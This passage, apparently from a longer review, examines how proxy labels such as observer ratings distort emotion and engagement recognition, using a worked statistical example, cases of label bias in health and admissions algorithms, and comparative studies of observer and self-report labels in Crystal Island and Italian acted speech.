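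Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on how much label error is random in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*. They analysed 500 pairs of sentences that four annotators had labelled for whether one sentence follows from the other, and counted a label as an error if it differed from the consensus. Errors varied more between items (standard deviation 0.74 on the statistical model's scale) than between annotators (0.30) or labelling rounds (0.22). Some items misled people regardless of who was labelling, and a model may be able to learn which items those are. This method misses errors that all four annotators shared, because those become the consensus.

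### A worked example

Suppose that two things affect how engaged a student looks. C is felt engagement, and D is a habit of looking attentive, which some people have more than others. They are independent, and each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A rater's label is

L = 0.4C + 0.8D + *e*,

where *e* is that rater's own random noise, with a variance of 0.2. The label's variance is 0.16 + 0.64 + 0.2 = 1.

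Two raters with independent noise share the part 0.4C + 0.8D, so their labels correlate at 0.80, which would please most developers. But each label's correlation with felt engagement, C, is only 0.40. Hiring more raters barely helps, because averaging reduces *e* but does not change D. With ten raters, the reliability of the average label rises to 0.98, but its correlation with C rises only to 0.44.

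What a model learns from these labels depends on what the video reveals.

| What the video reveals | Best prediction of the label | Correlation with the label | Correlation with felt engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both C and D | 0.4C + 0.8D | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Only D | 0.8D | 0.80 | 0 |
| Only C | 0.4C | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Only a mixture, 0.8C + 0.6D | 0.64C + 0.48D | 0.80 | 0.80 |

A benchmark that scores models against held-out labels would rank the model given only C last, although it is the only perfect measure of felt engagement. Two models would tie at 0.80, one of which has nothing to do with felt engagement.

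In the same example, suppose one group of students has the same felt engagement as everyone else but an average D one unit lower, perhaps because they learned to listen with their eyes down. A model that predicts 0.4C + 0.8D will score them 0.8 lower on average. Another student's felt engagement would have to fall by two standard deviations to lower their score that much. If all these quantities are normally distributed and a school sets its cutoff to flag the lowest-scoring 10% of the other students, it will flag about 35% of this group.

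These coefficients are invented, and D could have a much smaller weight in practice. Researchers can estimate that weight only if they have evidence about C that doesn't come from the same raters, such as self-reports.

### How much a good score guarantees

Developers usually know how well their model correlates with the label. Sometimes they also know, from a separate study, how well the label correlates with the construct. These two correlations don't determine how well the model correlates with the construct. If a model correlates 0.8 with a label that correlates 0.4 with felt engagement, the model's correlation with felt engagement could be far from the product of the two, 0.32.

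Write *r*₁ for the correlation between model and label, and *r*₂ for the correlation between label and construct. After rescaling everything to a variance of 1, one can split the model's output into *r*₁L and a remainder unrelated to L, with variance 1 − *r*₁². The construct splits in the same way into *r*₂L and a remainder with variance 1 − *r*₂². The correlation between model and construct is *r*₁*r*₂ plus the covariance of the two remainders. A covariance cannot exceed the product of the standard deviations in either direction, so the correlation must lie within

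*r*₁*r*₂ ± √((1 − *r*₁²)(1 − *r*₂²)).

For correlations of 0.8 and 0.4, the range is about −0.23 to 0.87. The two tied models in the table fall inside it, at 0 and 0.80. Multiplying the correlations gives the right answer only if what the model picks up beyond the label is uncorrelated with what the label misses.

The range excludes zero only when *r*₁² + *r*₂² is greater than 1. If the model correlates with the label at 0.8, the label must correlate with the construct at more than 0.6 to guarantee that the model measures the construct at all. Most models will do better than the lower limit, but a validation study that compares the model only with the label cannot rule it out.

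### Correcting for noise

Random error in either of two measures weakens the correlation between them, an effect called attenuation. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. A measure's reliability is the share of variance in its observed scores that comes from the "true score", and it is 0.80 in the worked example.

When researchers compare labels with self-reports, the correction keeps them from blaming the label for noise in the self-reports. Suppose that students' self-reports measure felt engagement, C, with a reliability of 0.7, and that their noise is unrelated to everything else. The label will correlate with the self-reports at about 0.33. Dividing by √0.7 gives 0.40, the label's actual correlation with felt engagement. Dividing by √0.8 as well gives 0.45, the correlation that the average of a very large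 panel of raters would reach.

The correction for attenuation misleads when someone applies it to a model and its own label. The model that predicts 0.4C + 0.8D correlates with the label at 0.89, and dividing by √0.8 gives exactly 1. The model's correlation with felt engagement is still 0.45, but a developer might conclude from the corrected figure that it measures engagement perfectly and that only careless raters keep it from a perfect test score. The "true score" of reliability theory is whatever stays the same from one rater to the next, and in this example D accounts for 80% of its variance. Even the model that detects only D would get a corrected correlation of 0.89.

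The formula also assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. When students rate themselves while watching their own recordings, as in K-EmoCon, their faces may influence both their answers and the observers' labels. Some of the correlation is then due to shared error, and the correction inflates it further. If the reliabilities are too low, the corrected correlation can exceed 1, which is impossible. For example, an observed correlation of 0.6 with reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 becomes 1.10. The corrected figure also describes measures without noise, but a school has to act on noisy ones.

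Attenuation also affects research that uses labels as data. Suppose that half of a class is engaged, that engaged students score 10 points higher in the exam, and that a random 10% of the labels in each half are wrong. The gap between students labelled engaged and students labelled bored will be 8 points. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) warns that labels can bias a later analysis even when more than 90% of them are accurate, and offers a correction that uses at least three imperfect labels for each item in place of a gold standard. Like Dawid-Skene, latent class analysis, an older method of this type, cannot correct an error that the raters share, such as responding to D.

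### Predicting A while hoping for B

US hospitals have already had this problem on a large scale. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) argue in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* that algorithms trained on a mismeasured proxy can reproduce and scale up racial bias, and that this mechanism is harder to detect than others.

A well-known example of a proxy label comes from a commercial algorithm that helped health systems choose patients for extra care. The extra care was for people with complex health needs, but the algorithm predicted the cost of patients' care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score, because unequal access to care meant that less money was spent on Black patients. Removing the disparity would have raised Black patients'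 share of those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The usual checks would have missed the bias. In *Human and Machine Intelligence in Medicine*, a 2021 talk, Mullainathan pointed out that the algorithm's predictions of health care use were well calibrated for both Black and white patients. But Black patients used less care at every level of health, so even accurate predictions of use were biased as predictions of health. A better algorithm for predicting cost would have had the same problem, so the label had to change. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a label that combined predicted cost with predicted health. The new label reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

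In affect recognition, the label is how engaged or angry someone looks to a rater, and the target is how they feel. If raters underrate how engaged one group of students feels, a developer could show that a model predicts the raters' labels equally well for every group, and the model would still underrate that group's engagement.

Mullainathan's other medical example is closer to the choice between observer labels and self-report. Physicians grade arthritis of the knee from X-rays, and these grades explain only about 10% of the variation in patients' pain. The racial gap in pain scores was 10.6 points, and adjusting for the grades reduced it only to 9.7. A model trained on the grades would have reproduced the physicians' errors, so the researchers trained one to predict the patients' own pain scores from the same X-rays. It detected signs in the images that the grades did not reflect. These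 signs accounted for more of the gap, which left less to attribute to causes outside the knee, such as stress or poorer access to medication.

Self-report was the better label in that study because the researchers wanted to explain pain. Still, as with any other label, the best predictor of reported pain is E[L|X], the expected label given the input. If an X-ray reveals a patient's race, a model could use race to predict differences in pain that arise outside the knee, so a study of this kind has to rule that out.

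### More inputs can make it worse

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, prove that giving a model an extra input can improve its predictions of a proxy label while making its predictions of the true outcome worse. When the prediction is linear in the extra input, this is guaranteed if, among people who are alike on the other inputs, the extra input correlates with the proxy but is either uncorrelated with the true outcome or correlated with it in the opposite direction. Machine-learning engineers often include every input they have, on the grounds that useless ones do no harm, but with a proxy label this can make the model worse at predicting the true outcome.

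The worked example can produce this reversal. Suppose C and D stay constant from one term to the next, and a model predicts a student's next rating from last term's. Its predictions correlate 0.80 with the new rating and 0.40 with felt engagement. With D as an added input, the best prediction becomes 0.44 times the old rating plus 0.44 times D. Its correlation with the new rating rises to 0.84, but its correlation with felt engagement falls to 0.21. Of two students with the same old rating, the one who habitually looks more attentive needed less real engagement to earn it, so the best estimate of C would subtract 0.89 for each unit of D, whereas the model adds 0.44.

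Zanger-Tishler and colleagues found a similar effect in the health-cost data, using a public version that imitates the original records to protect patients' privacy. They trained one model to predict cost from 150 variables, and another to predict it from only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past costs and demographics. At every programme size they tested, the smaller model found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases in the following year. It also enrolled more Black patients.

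A model can reproduce a bias in its labels only if it can predict that bias from its inputs. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, give a formula for the case where the label bias depends only on a person's group. The amount by which the best predictor favours men is the sum of two terms. The first is the gap it would show if trained on true scores. The second is the difference in label bias between men and women, multiplied by how much switching the signs of gender in an application changes the probability, given the model's inputs, that the applicant is male.

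In a study of 1,112 applications to a master's programme, researchers treated the admissions officers' scores, on a scale from 4 to 20, as the truth. They then biased the scores by adding up to 2.5 points on average for men and subtracting the same for women. The models read the applications as embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that summarise a text. The models did not receive the applicants' gender, but switching names, pronouns and similar cues changed the estimated probability by 0.91. The models therefore learned nearly all of the added bias. When the added bias was largest, the share of women in the top 20% fell to almost zero, and the true scores of the people selected also fell.

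With names and pronouns neutralised, a model could still tell men's applications from women's. Given a random pair with one of each, it identified which was which about 81% of the time. It worked better to rate each application on 396 criteria that admissions staff considered relevant and to train only on those ratings. The model limited to these criteria had lower error on the true scores than models given the full embeddings, though it had higher error on the corrupted scores.

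The same pattern appears in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), which found that biased labels did more damage to fairness in datasets whose inputs revealed group membership. In two datasets whose inputs only weakly indicated group membership, even the strongest label bias made no significant difference.

A developer of engagement software could likewise restrict a model to cues that teachers consider relevant, such as gaze and note-taking. This would help if raters' bias came from skin colour or clothing, but it would do little about D, because a habit of looking attentive affects gaze and posture, which any list of relevant cues would include. Isley and colleagues found a comparable limit in their data when they biased the scores in favour of economics, business and engineering graduates, whose subjects were among the criteria. The quality of the selected class fell as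 the bias grew.

### Where the label goes wrong

Guerdan and colleagues use causal diagrams of how training data come about to identify five sources of what they call target variable bias. Which sources apply depends on whether the decision a model supports can affect the outcome the label records.

| Source of bias | How it arises | Example in education |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome measurement error | The label differs systematically from the construct | Raters mistake a resting face for boredom |
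| Intervention effects | Past decisions changed the outcome | Tutoring saved students who would otherwise have dropped out |
| Selective labels | The outcome is known only after some decisions | Course results exist only for admitted students |
| Selection bias | Personal characteristics influenced past decisions, so some groups are over- or under-represented | A college admitted few students from certain schools |
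| Confounding | Something missing from the data influenced both decision and outcome | A tutor chose students after private conversations about trouble at home |

When annotators label recordings, outcome measurement error is the only one of the five sources that applies, because a decision made with the model cannot change what is in an existing clip. That one source can still be a serious problem, since it was the only fault in the worked example. The other four appear when developers use outcomes such as dropping out as a proxy for disengagement, or retrain a system on lessons in which teachers were already responding to its scores. A phone app that asks people how they feel only when it detects stress creates selective labels.

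The paper recommends treating model development as two steps. The first is a measurement model, which estimates the construct from the available data, and the second is a prediction model, which predicts that estimate from the inputs. Held-out accuracy tests only the prediction model. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experiments on how people make decisions with AI and found that 66 treated the label as equal to the construct.

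In the Oracle Test, a thought experiment from earlier work on child welfare, one imagines a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and considers what could still go wrong. In the worked example, the predictions of an oracle that reproduces a single rater's labels exactly, including the noise, correlate 0.40 with felt engagement. An ordinary model does slightly better, at 0.45, because it averages the noise away.

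### When a proxy is harmless

A proxy label does no harm if its errors are unrelated to the input. The predictable part of the error is then constant, so the model learns the construct up to a shift. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that when the proxy and the true outcome differ only by independent noise, the usual advice that more information helps generally holds. The errors can still be large. If a student's reputation swayed the raters but left no trace in the video, it would act as noise, and a model could end up more valid than its own labels. Its test score would still look poor because the test labels contain the same noise.

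A proxy label also causes no problem if the decision depends only on the proxy, as when a presentation coach wants to know whether a speaker comes across as nervous. But if the coach uses the score to decide who needs help with anxiety, the decision depends on how anxious the speaker feels.

An error that matters for one use of a model may not matter for another. With the class-dependent errors described earlier, the probability of the label "engaged" rises steadily with the probability of being engaged, so the model still ranks students correctly even though its 50% cut-off is in the wrong place. If the raters' error rates are known, one can correct the cut-off as well. Comparing a student's scores over time can also help. If D is a fixed habit, it cancels when a teacher subtracts a student's score last week from today's, and the model that predicts 0.4C + 0.8D then tracks changes in felt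 engagement perfectly. The model that detects only D would show no change, however much the student's felt engagement changed. But a bad night's sleep can alter how attentive someone looks, so part of D may not cancel.

None of these conditions can be checked from the labels alone. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) distinguishes constructs that nobody can observe, such as true criminal behaviour, from those that someone could have measured but didn't. Felt engagement falls between the two because students can report it, though imperfectly. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting the true outcome for a small subset of people when it would be too expensive to collect for everyone. Even a subset too small for training can be large enough to check a model. If self-reports are as reliable as assumed above, they would correlate at about 0.37 with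 the output of the model that captures both C and D, and at 0 with the output of the model that captures only D. A hundred students would usually be enough to detect that difference.

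## Experiments that compare labels on the same data

The worked example used invented coefficients. To find out how much the choice of label matters for real people, researchers have to label the same people in two ways and train a model on each set of labels under the same conditions. Few teams do this, partly because it doubles the work of labelling. Two studies come close, one of schoolchildren playing a science game and the other of acted speech in Italian.

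### Observers and students in Crystal Island

Zambrano, Nasiar and colleagues (2024), in *Says Who?*, studied 124 middle-school students in the south-eastern United States who played the game Crystal Island in science lessons for about an hour on each of two days. Players investigate an outbreak of illness at a remote research station by questioning characters, reading about microbiology and testing objects for viruses and bacteria.

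While the students played, two trained observers coded their emotions using BROMP (the Baker Rodrigo Ocumpaugh Monitoring Protocol), a widely used method of classroom observation. The observer moves from student to student in a fixed order, watches each for up to 20 seconds, and records the first state they see: boredom, confusion, frustration, delight or engaged concentration. To qualify, observers must reach a kappa above 0.6 with their trainer. They skip students who are clearly upset about something other than the software, whereas someone labelling a video later might not be able to identify the cause. The two observers recorded 1,716 codes, about 14 per student.

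The students also reported their own feelings. A character in the game sent a text message asking how they felt, and they chose from bored, focused, confused, frustrated, happy and nervous. Of the 547 reports, 520 were answers to prompts at milestones, such as finishing the tutorial or testing three hypotheses, and the other 27 were voluntary. The team trained its models on 463 of the reports.

Observers coded engaged concentration 82.2% of the time, while students said they were focused in only 28.9% of their reports. Students most often reported boredom (31.7%), which observers recorded in only 4.7% of their codes. Timing may explain part of this gap. Students were prompted just after finishing a task, when they may have been less absorbed than in the middle of it, whereas observers sampled the whole session. Earlier studies with other designs also found much more boredom in self-reports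 than in observation, so timing is unlikely to explain all of it.

### Training two sets of detectors

The team then trained a separate detector for each state and each kind of label. The detectors estimated the probability of a state from 20-second clips of the game's log rather than from camera data, using features such as the length of the last action, the number of articles reread and the time spent testing hypotheses. A few features came from a survey about the students' taste in video games. The features for both sets of detectors were drawn from the same 220 candidates, and the team tested the detectors on students whose data had not been used in training.

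The observers' codes were more numerous and far less balanced than the self-reports, so the team also trained a third set of detectors on a subset of the codes. For engaged concentration, they kept all 305 codes for other states but only 125 of the 1,411 codes for concentration. This reduced concentration to 29% of the sample, about the same as in the self-reports, and made the two samples similar in size. Resampling did not remove the difference in when the two kinds of labels were collected.

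The table gives accuracy as AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random clip with the state above a random clip without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The last column gives the correlation between the two detectors for each state when the team ran both on 15,964 clips. These figures are for detectors trained on the full set of observer codes.

| State (students' word) | Observer codes | Self-reports | AUC, observer labels | AUC, self-report labels | Correlation between detectors |
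|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boredom (bored) | 4.7% | 31.7% | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| Engaged concentration (focused) | 82.2% | 28.9% | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| Confusion (confused) | 6.6% | 13.4% | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| Delight (happy) | 1.3% | 16.8% | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| Frustration (frustrated) | 5.1% | 7.6% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.16 |

With thinned codes, the AUC of the observer-trained boredom detector stayed at 0.80 but its kappa rose from 0.20 to 0.47, so the low kappa was mostly a result of how rarely observers recorded boredom. The boredom detector trained on self-reports had a kappa of 0.21. Zambrano and colleagues take the difference as a sign that observers label boredom more consistently than students do. Another possible reason is that observers can see some of the behaviour that the log records, such as a student wandering aimlessly around the island. Labels based on visible behaviour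 should be easier to predict from the log, whether or not they are closer to what the student feels.

The detectors also relied on different features. Of the 34 features that the self-report detectors selected, only three also appeared in an observer-trained detector for the same state. Zambrano and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of label carry different signals, but their table of selected features shows about as little overlap between detectors trained on the same kind of label. Across the 45 combinations of five states and nine feature types, the self-report detectors shared a feature type with the original observer-trained detectors in 11, while the two sets of observer-trained detectors, one using all the codes and the other the thinned ones, shared a type with each other in 10. With so few examples and so many overlapping features to choose from, the selection seems unstable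 even when the kind of label stays the same.

### The Campbell and Fiske test

The correlations between detectors are better evidence because Campbell and Fiske's rule applies to them directly. Here the methods are observation and self-report and the traits are the five states, so detectors for the same state should correlate more strongly than detectors for different states.

Observer-trained and self-report detectors of the same state should correlate more with each other than with detectors of other states. Delight and frustration pass this test. Focus produces a tie, because the observer-trained concentration detector correlates at 0.20 with both self-reported focus and self-reported confusion. Boredom fails, because the self-report boredom detector correlates at 0.17 with observer-trained confusion but at 0.09 with observer-trained boredom. Confusion fails more clearly, because its observer-trained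 and self-report detectors are almost uncorrelated.

Detectors this weak can't be expected to correlate strongly, even if their labels measure the same thing. Suppose both boredom detectors tracked the same state, which was present in 32% of clips, with the accuracies in the table, independent errors and normally distributed scores. Their scores would correlate at only about 0.13. The same calculation gives 0.12 for delight, 0.07 for focus and 0.03 for frustration, all lower than the correlations the team found. However, the errors are probably not independent, since both detectors use the same log.

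The ordering is also uncertain because the detectors are weak. The observer-trained boredom detector learned from only 81 codes of boredom, and a different 81 might have reversed the order of 0.09 and 0.17. A useful control would be to train two detectors on separate halves of the observers' codes and correlate their outputs. If that correlation were also near 0.1, the low correlation between observer-trained and self-report detectors would be weak evidence about the labels.

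### Links to interest and learning

Before playing, students filled in questionnaires on their interest in science and their self-efficacy, meaning their confidence that they could do well at it. They also took a knowledge test, and 46 of them took it again afterwards. Students with higher average scores on the self-report boredom detector tended to have lower self-efficacy (a correlation of −0.29) and lower interest (−0.31). Higher scores on the observer-trained boredom detector correlated with lower interest (−0.27) and smaller learning gains (−0.39). Scores on the observer-trained delight detector correlated positively with interest (0.29). No other correlation was significant after correction for multiple tests.

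Zambrano and colleagues suggest that self-reports reflect students' underlying motivation, while observers' labels reflect more of what is happening in the moment. The self-report detectors used the survey of game preferences more often, which fits this account because those answers stay the same throughout the session. But a detector could also use stable traits to predict which students tend to answer "bored", just as a camera model could use them to predict which students tend to look attentive.

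The statistical support for this division of labour is weak. The self-report boredom detector's correlation with learning gains (−0.23) was not significant, but with 46 students it is too close to the other detector's −0.39 to show that the two differ.

Later analyses of the same students also gave mixed results. *The Influence of Different Measurement Approaches on Student Affect Transitions* (Nasiar, Zambrano and colleagues, 2024) examined how students moved from one state to the next. The self-report detectors distinguished students with high learning gains from those with low gains (p = 0.04), while the observer-trained detectors did not (p = 0.11), though the comparison involved only six students against nine. In *The Half-Life of Epistemic Emotions* (Zambrano, Ocumpaugh and colleagues, 2025), the observer-trained detectors were more sensitive to motivation than the self-report detectors.

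The choice of label greatly affected estimates of how long emotions last. *The Half-Life of Epistemic Emotions* defines a state's half-life as the time after which a student is as likely to have left it as to be still in it. For boredom, this was 319 seconds with the observer-trained detectors and 93 seconds with the self-report ones. For engaged concentration, it was 260 and 62 seconds. Label frequency explains some of the gap for concentration. A detector that assigned "concentration" to clips at random would produce a half-life of about 70 seconds if it labeled 82% of clips that way, and 11 seconds if it labeled 29%. Frequency cannot explain the gap for boredom, which observers recorded less often than students reported it. A tutoring program designed to step in after three minutes of continuous boredom would behave very differently depending on whose labels its developers used.

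The same paper discusses an earlier laboratory study in which students and outside judges labeled recordings every 20 seconds. Engagement lasted longer in the students' labels (26 seconds) than in the judges' (14 seconds), the reverse of the result in Crystal Island. The method of collecting labels may therefore matter as much as who supplies them.

None of these follow-ups is an independent replication. *Emotions in Action* (Zambrano, Ocumpaugh and colleagues, 2026) still applies detectors from the original study to the data collected in 2023.

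### Intended and perceived emotion in acted speech

Acted speech avoids the timing problem because the instruction to the speaker and the listeners' judgements concern the same clip. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2018) reported an early experiment of this kind in *MES-P*. Sixteen Chinese students recorded 5,376 sentences in seven states: neutral, and moderate and intense versions of joy, anger and sadness. Seven other students rated each clip for valence and arousal, and the team converted each clip's average rating to the nearest of the seven states.

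Xiao and colleagues trained one model on the intended emotions and another on the perceived ones, then tested each against both sets of labels. Accuracy was nearly the same in all four combinations, from 44.4% to 46.5%. With only the neutral and intense states, it was between 66.6% and 67.6%.

The speakers could re-record each sentence until they were satisfied with it, and individual raters then matched the intended state 86.5% of the time, so the intended and perceived labels mostly agreed. A model that is wrong on more than half of the clips is too inaccurate to reveal differences between such similar labels, so this comparison does not show that intention and perception are interchangeable.

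Giordano, Giacomelli and colleagues (2026), in *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition*, had better models and labels that disagreed more often. They analysed Emozionalmente, a collection of 6,902 clips from 431 Italian speakers. In each clip, the speaker acted a requested emotion (anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise or neutrality). Five listeners independently chose one of the seven for each clip.

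A single listener's choice matched the intended emotion 66.4% of the time. The plurality (the emotion with the most votes) matched it for 79.1% of clips. Voting helps because listeners who miss the intended emotion often choose different emotions from one another, so the intended emotion can win with only two or three votes. The plurality matched most often for neutral speech (92%) and least often for fear (67%), which listeners often heard as sadness.

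In all 1,792 clips where the five listeners agreed, they chose the intended emotion. This is surprising, because when exactly four agreed, they chose a different emotion in 13% of clips, or about 250. One would expect all five to have agreed on an unintended emotion at least a few times. Perhaps the creators of the corpus left out clips in which nobody recognised the intended emotion. If so, the agreement figures are somewhat too high for acted speech in general.

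The emotion people perceive in a performance also depends on whether they hear it, see it or both, so it is not a fixed property of the performance. In CREMA-D, people recognised the intended emotion about 41% of the time from sound alone. *CHUCKLE* (2025) reports 64.3% for video alone and 72.2% for both together. Even with both, people recognised intended sadness only 32.3% of the time.

### Matched models, different answer keys

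Giordano and colleagues compared the labels using three existing speech models, XLS-R, HuBERT and WavLM. These models had learned general patterns of speech from large amounts of audio without emotion labels. At each layer, they convert every short slice of a clip into a long list of numbers. The team froze the models so that the emotion labels could not change these lists, and trained only small classifiers, called probes, on them.

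They trained probes on three targets: the intended emotion, the emotion with the most votes, and the full distribution of votes. For each target, they tried the same 63 combinations of speech model, layer and probe, with the same clips and settings, and repeated each combination five times. No speaker appeared in more than one of the training, validation and test sets.

The score was unweighted average recall, the share of each emotion's clips classified correctly, averaged over the seven emotions. The best probe trained and tested on intended emotions scored 0.825, and the best one trained and tested on pluralities scored 0.746. Scores for predicting the plurality were lower in all 63 combinations, by 0.065 on average.

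Both the training labels and the answer key changed between the two scores, so the difference doesn't show that models are better at recognising intended emotion because it is the truer label. When the team tested all the probes against the plurality, the emotion listeners chose most often, those trained on intended emotions scored 0.739 and those trained on the plurality scored 0.731, averaged over nine selected combinations. Training on listeners' judgements gave no advantage in predicting the plurality.

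The plurality is harder to predict mainly where listeners disagree. Probes trained on it were right for 92.3% of test clips with a unanimous vote, but for only 44.0% of clips where the winning emotion had two of the five votes. They were right for 48.4% of ties, which the team had broken by always choosing the emotion that came first in a fixed list. Nearly all ties with five votes are between two emotions, so a model that always identified both leading emotions and then picked one at random would score about 50%. A low score on tied clips may therefore be due more to the arbitrary tie-breaking rule than to a poor model.

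The models' errors also somewhat resembled the listeners' errors. For each probe, the team listed the ten pairs of emotions that the probe confused most often and counted how many were also among the listeners' ten most confused pairs. The average was 6.6 for probes trained on intended emotions and 7.3 for those trained on the full votes. Seven emotions form only 21 pairs, so two random lists of ten would share about 4.8 on average.

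The experiment covers one acted corpus in one language, and the team chose its best probes by their scores on the test set, so the main results are slightly optimistic. Neither label records what the speakers felt. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) examined that separate question by testing models trained on observers' labels against speakers' self-reports.

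### Training on every vote

If three listeners hear joy and two hear surprise, the plurality label is joy, while the full distribution gives the model a target of 0.6 for joy and 0.4 for surprise. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that a classifier's target should be a distribution when annotators systematically disagree, because the classifier already outputs a probability for each class.

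In Emozionalmente, training probes on full distributions hardly changed which emotion they ranked first, but it changed the probabilities a great deal. Their score against the plurality was 0.736, compared with 0.731 for probes trained on the plurality. The team measured how far the probabilities were from the actual votes with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between predicted and observed shares. For the clip with three votes for joy and two for surprise, a model that predicts 0.95 for joy and 0.05 for surprise scores 0.245, while one that predicts 0.65 and 0.35 scores 0.005. Both models rank joy first, but only the second one's probabilities indicate that many people would hear surprise.

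| Training target | Score against plurality (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | KL divergence (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended emotion | 0.739 | 0.272 | 1.667 |
| Plurality | 0.731 | 0.236 | 1.223 |
| Full distribution | 0.736 | 0.162 | 0.510 |

KL divergence, the other measure in the table, heavily penalises a model for giving almost no probability to an emotion that some listeners chose. Training on full distributions reduced the divergence most on ambiguous clips, from 2.12 to 0.67 for ties.

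Some of this improvement might have come from making the model less confident. Label smoothing does that without extra votes, by moving a little probability from the chosen class to all the others. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) criticises research on vote distributions for omitting a comparison with label smoothing, and the experiment on Emozionalmente omits it too. For images, *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) found that training on full distributions of annotators' answers produced much better probabilities than either majority vote or label smoothing, which suggests that vote distributions can do more than reduce confidence.

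The same paper also tested training the model on one annotator's answer at a time, with each answer appearing in proportion to its votes, instead of on the averaged shares. With many annotators per image, the two methods worked equally well. With few, training on single answers gave better probabilities in all 12 conditions tested. Since emotion datasets often have only three to five raters per clip, this method is worth testing on speech. Five votes give only a rough estimate of how listeners in general would respond. If 60% of people hear joy in a clip, a panel of five will split three to two in favour of joy only about a third of the time.

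Another option is to model each annotator separately. The dissertation *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* describes a system that combines models of individual annotators with models trained on the group's majority label and on the share of votes each emotion received. The combined system had an average recall of 61.5%, the highest of the systems compared. The individual annotators' models were weak. One recognised happy speech reasonably well but neutral speech poorly, and another did the opposite, partly because the proportions of emotions in their annotators' labels differed.

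A vote distribution still records only observers' judgements, so a model that matches it closely will also reproduce any error that the observers share.

### Is one of the labels wrong?

When two labels disagree, one may be wrong, or they may capture different parts of a person's emotional state. For acted speech, the second explanation is clearly right in many cases. If a speaker follows an instruction to sound afraid and most listeners hear sadness, the records of the instruction and of what listeners heard are both correct. The listeners' most common choice could still be wrong, because another five listeners might favor a different emotion.

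Crystal Island is a harder case, since both labels are supposed to describe the student's state. Zambrano and colleagues reject the usual expectation that self-reports and observations should agree. They draw on the theory that people construct emotions from many internal and external signals, and argue that students and observers notice different ones. A student with no interest in microbiology might feel bored but work steadily, so an observer would see concentration. Another might get stuck, decide the game is wrong and lose the will to continue. He would report boredom, but an observer might see confusion. Such differences would account for the correlation of 0.17.

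Some disagreement also comes from forcing people to choose one answer. In *Semantic Differentiation in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025), people watched film clips and rated several emotions. They reported the emotion the clip was meant to evoke 96.6% of the time, but they reported others 89.4% of the time. In more than a fifth of cases, another emotion was the strongest. If people had been allowed only one answer, the clip would have seemed to fail in those cases, although the intended emotion was usually present.

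But ordinary error is just as plausible. A student may tap any answer to get rid of the message, or say "bored" because that is the acceptable answer among classmates. Observers may mistake a bored student who is looking at a screen for a concentrating one, and Zambrano and colleagues acknowledge that the observers may have included other states under engaged concentration. The study has no direct check on the observers, because the two of them never coded the same student at the same time.

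The idea that the labels are complementary is also too easy to fit to any result. A high correlation between the detectors would have counted as evidence of validity, while a low one counts as evidence that each label adds something. To test the idea, researchers would have to check whether each label improves predictions of some later outcome when the other is already known.

The closest evidence of this kind in Crystal Island concerns confusion. Students learned less if they spent more time in clips that both detectors classed as confused (a correlation of −0.40). The self-report detector classed some other clips as confused while the observer-trained detector classed them as concentrating. Time in these clips had no clear relation to learning (0.11) but correlated with greater interest in science (0.18). Perhaps interested students work through their confusion without showing it. But only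 20 students had any clips that both detectors classed as confused, learning gains were available for only 46, and the result is one of 24 correlations in that analysis.

If observers are making mistakes, a developer might improve their labels by giving them better training or more context. If they are correctly recording something other than the student's experience, better observers would only record that other thing more precisely, and the developer would also need self-reports.

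A stronger replication would collect both labels for the same moments and compare them before training a model. *DIPSER* (2025), a dataset of students filmed in classrooms, makes this possible because four experts and the student each labelled attention and emotion over time. But the students labelled their recordings a day later, so they could misremember how they had felt or how attentive they had been. The team also asked them to relabel any experiment in which they had marked fewer than three changes, so a student who had been steadily attentive or steadily bored would have had to find changes to report.

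## What faces show about felt emotion

The detectors in Crystal Island used game logs, but much commercial emotion recognition software uses camera images of faces. To report that a student is angry, such software has to detect that her eyebrows have moved down and together, classify that movement as an angry expression, and infer that she feels angry. If she is squinting at small print on the board, the software can detect the movement correctly and still wrongly report that she is angry. Each of these three inferences needs its own evidence, and researchers have collected much more of it for the first two than for the last.

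### A code for facial movement

The standard for the first inference is the Facial Action Coding System (FACS), which Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. It divides visible facial movement into numbered action units, each corresponding to one muscle or a small group. Unit 1 raises the inner eyebrows, unit 4 lowers the brow, unit 6 raises the cheeks and unit 12 pulls up the corners of the lips. A coder records which units are active and how strongly. Skiendziel, Rösch and Schultheiss (2019), in *Assessing the convergent validity between the automated emotion recognition software Noldus FaceReader*, put the training at about 100 hours and the coding at up to two hours for a minute of video.

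FACS only describes facial movements. A code such as "units 4, 5, 7 and 23 are active" can be true of someone who is angry, acting or trying to remember something. A separate set of rules links combinations of units to emotions. In one version, units 4, 5, 7 and 23 together stand for anger, and units 6 and 12 for happiness. Expert coders can agree almost perfectly about which units are active even if these rules are wrong.

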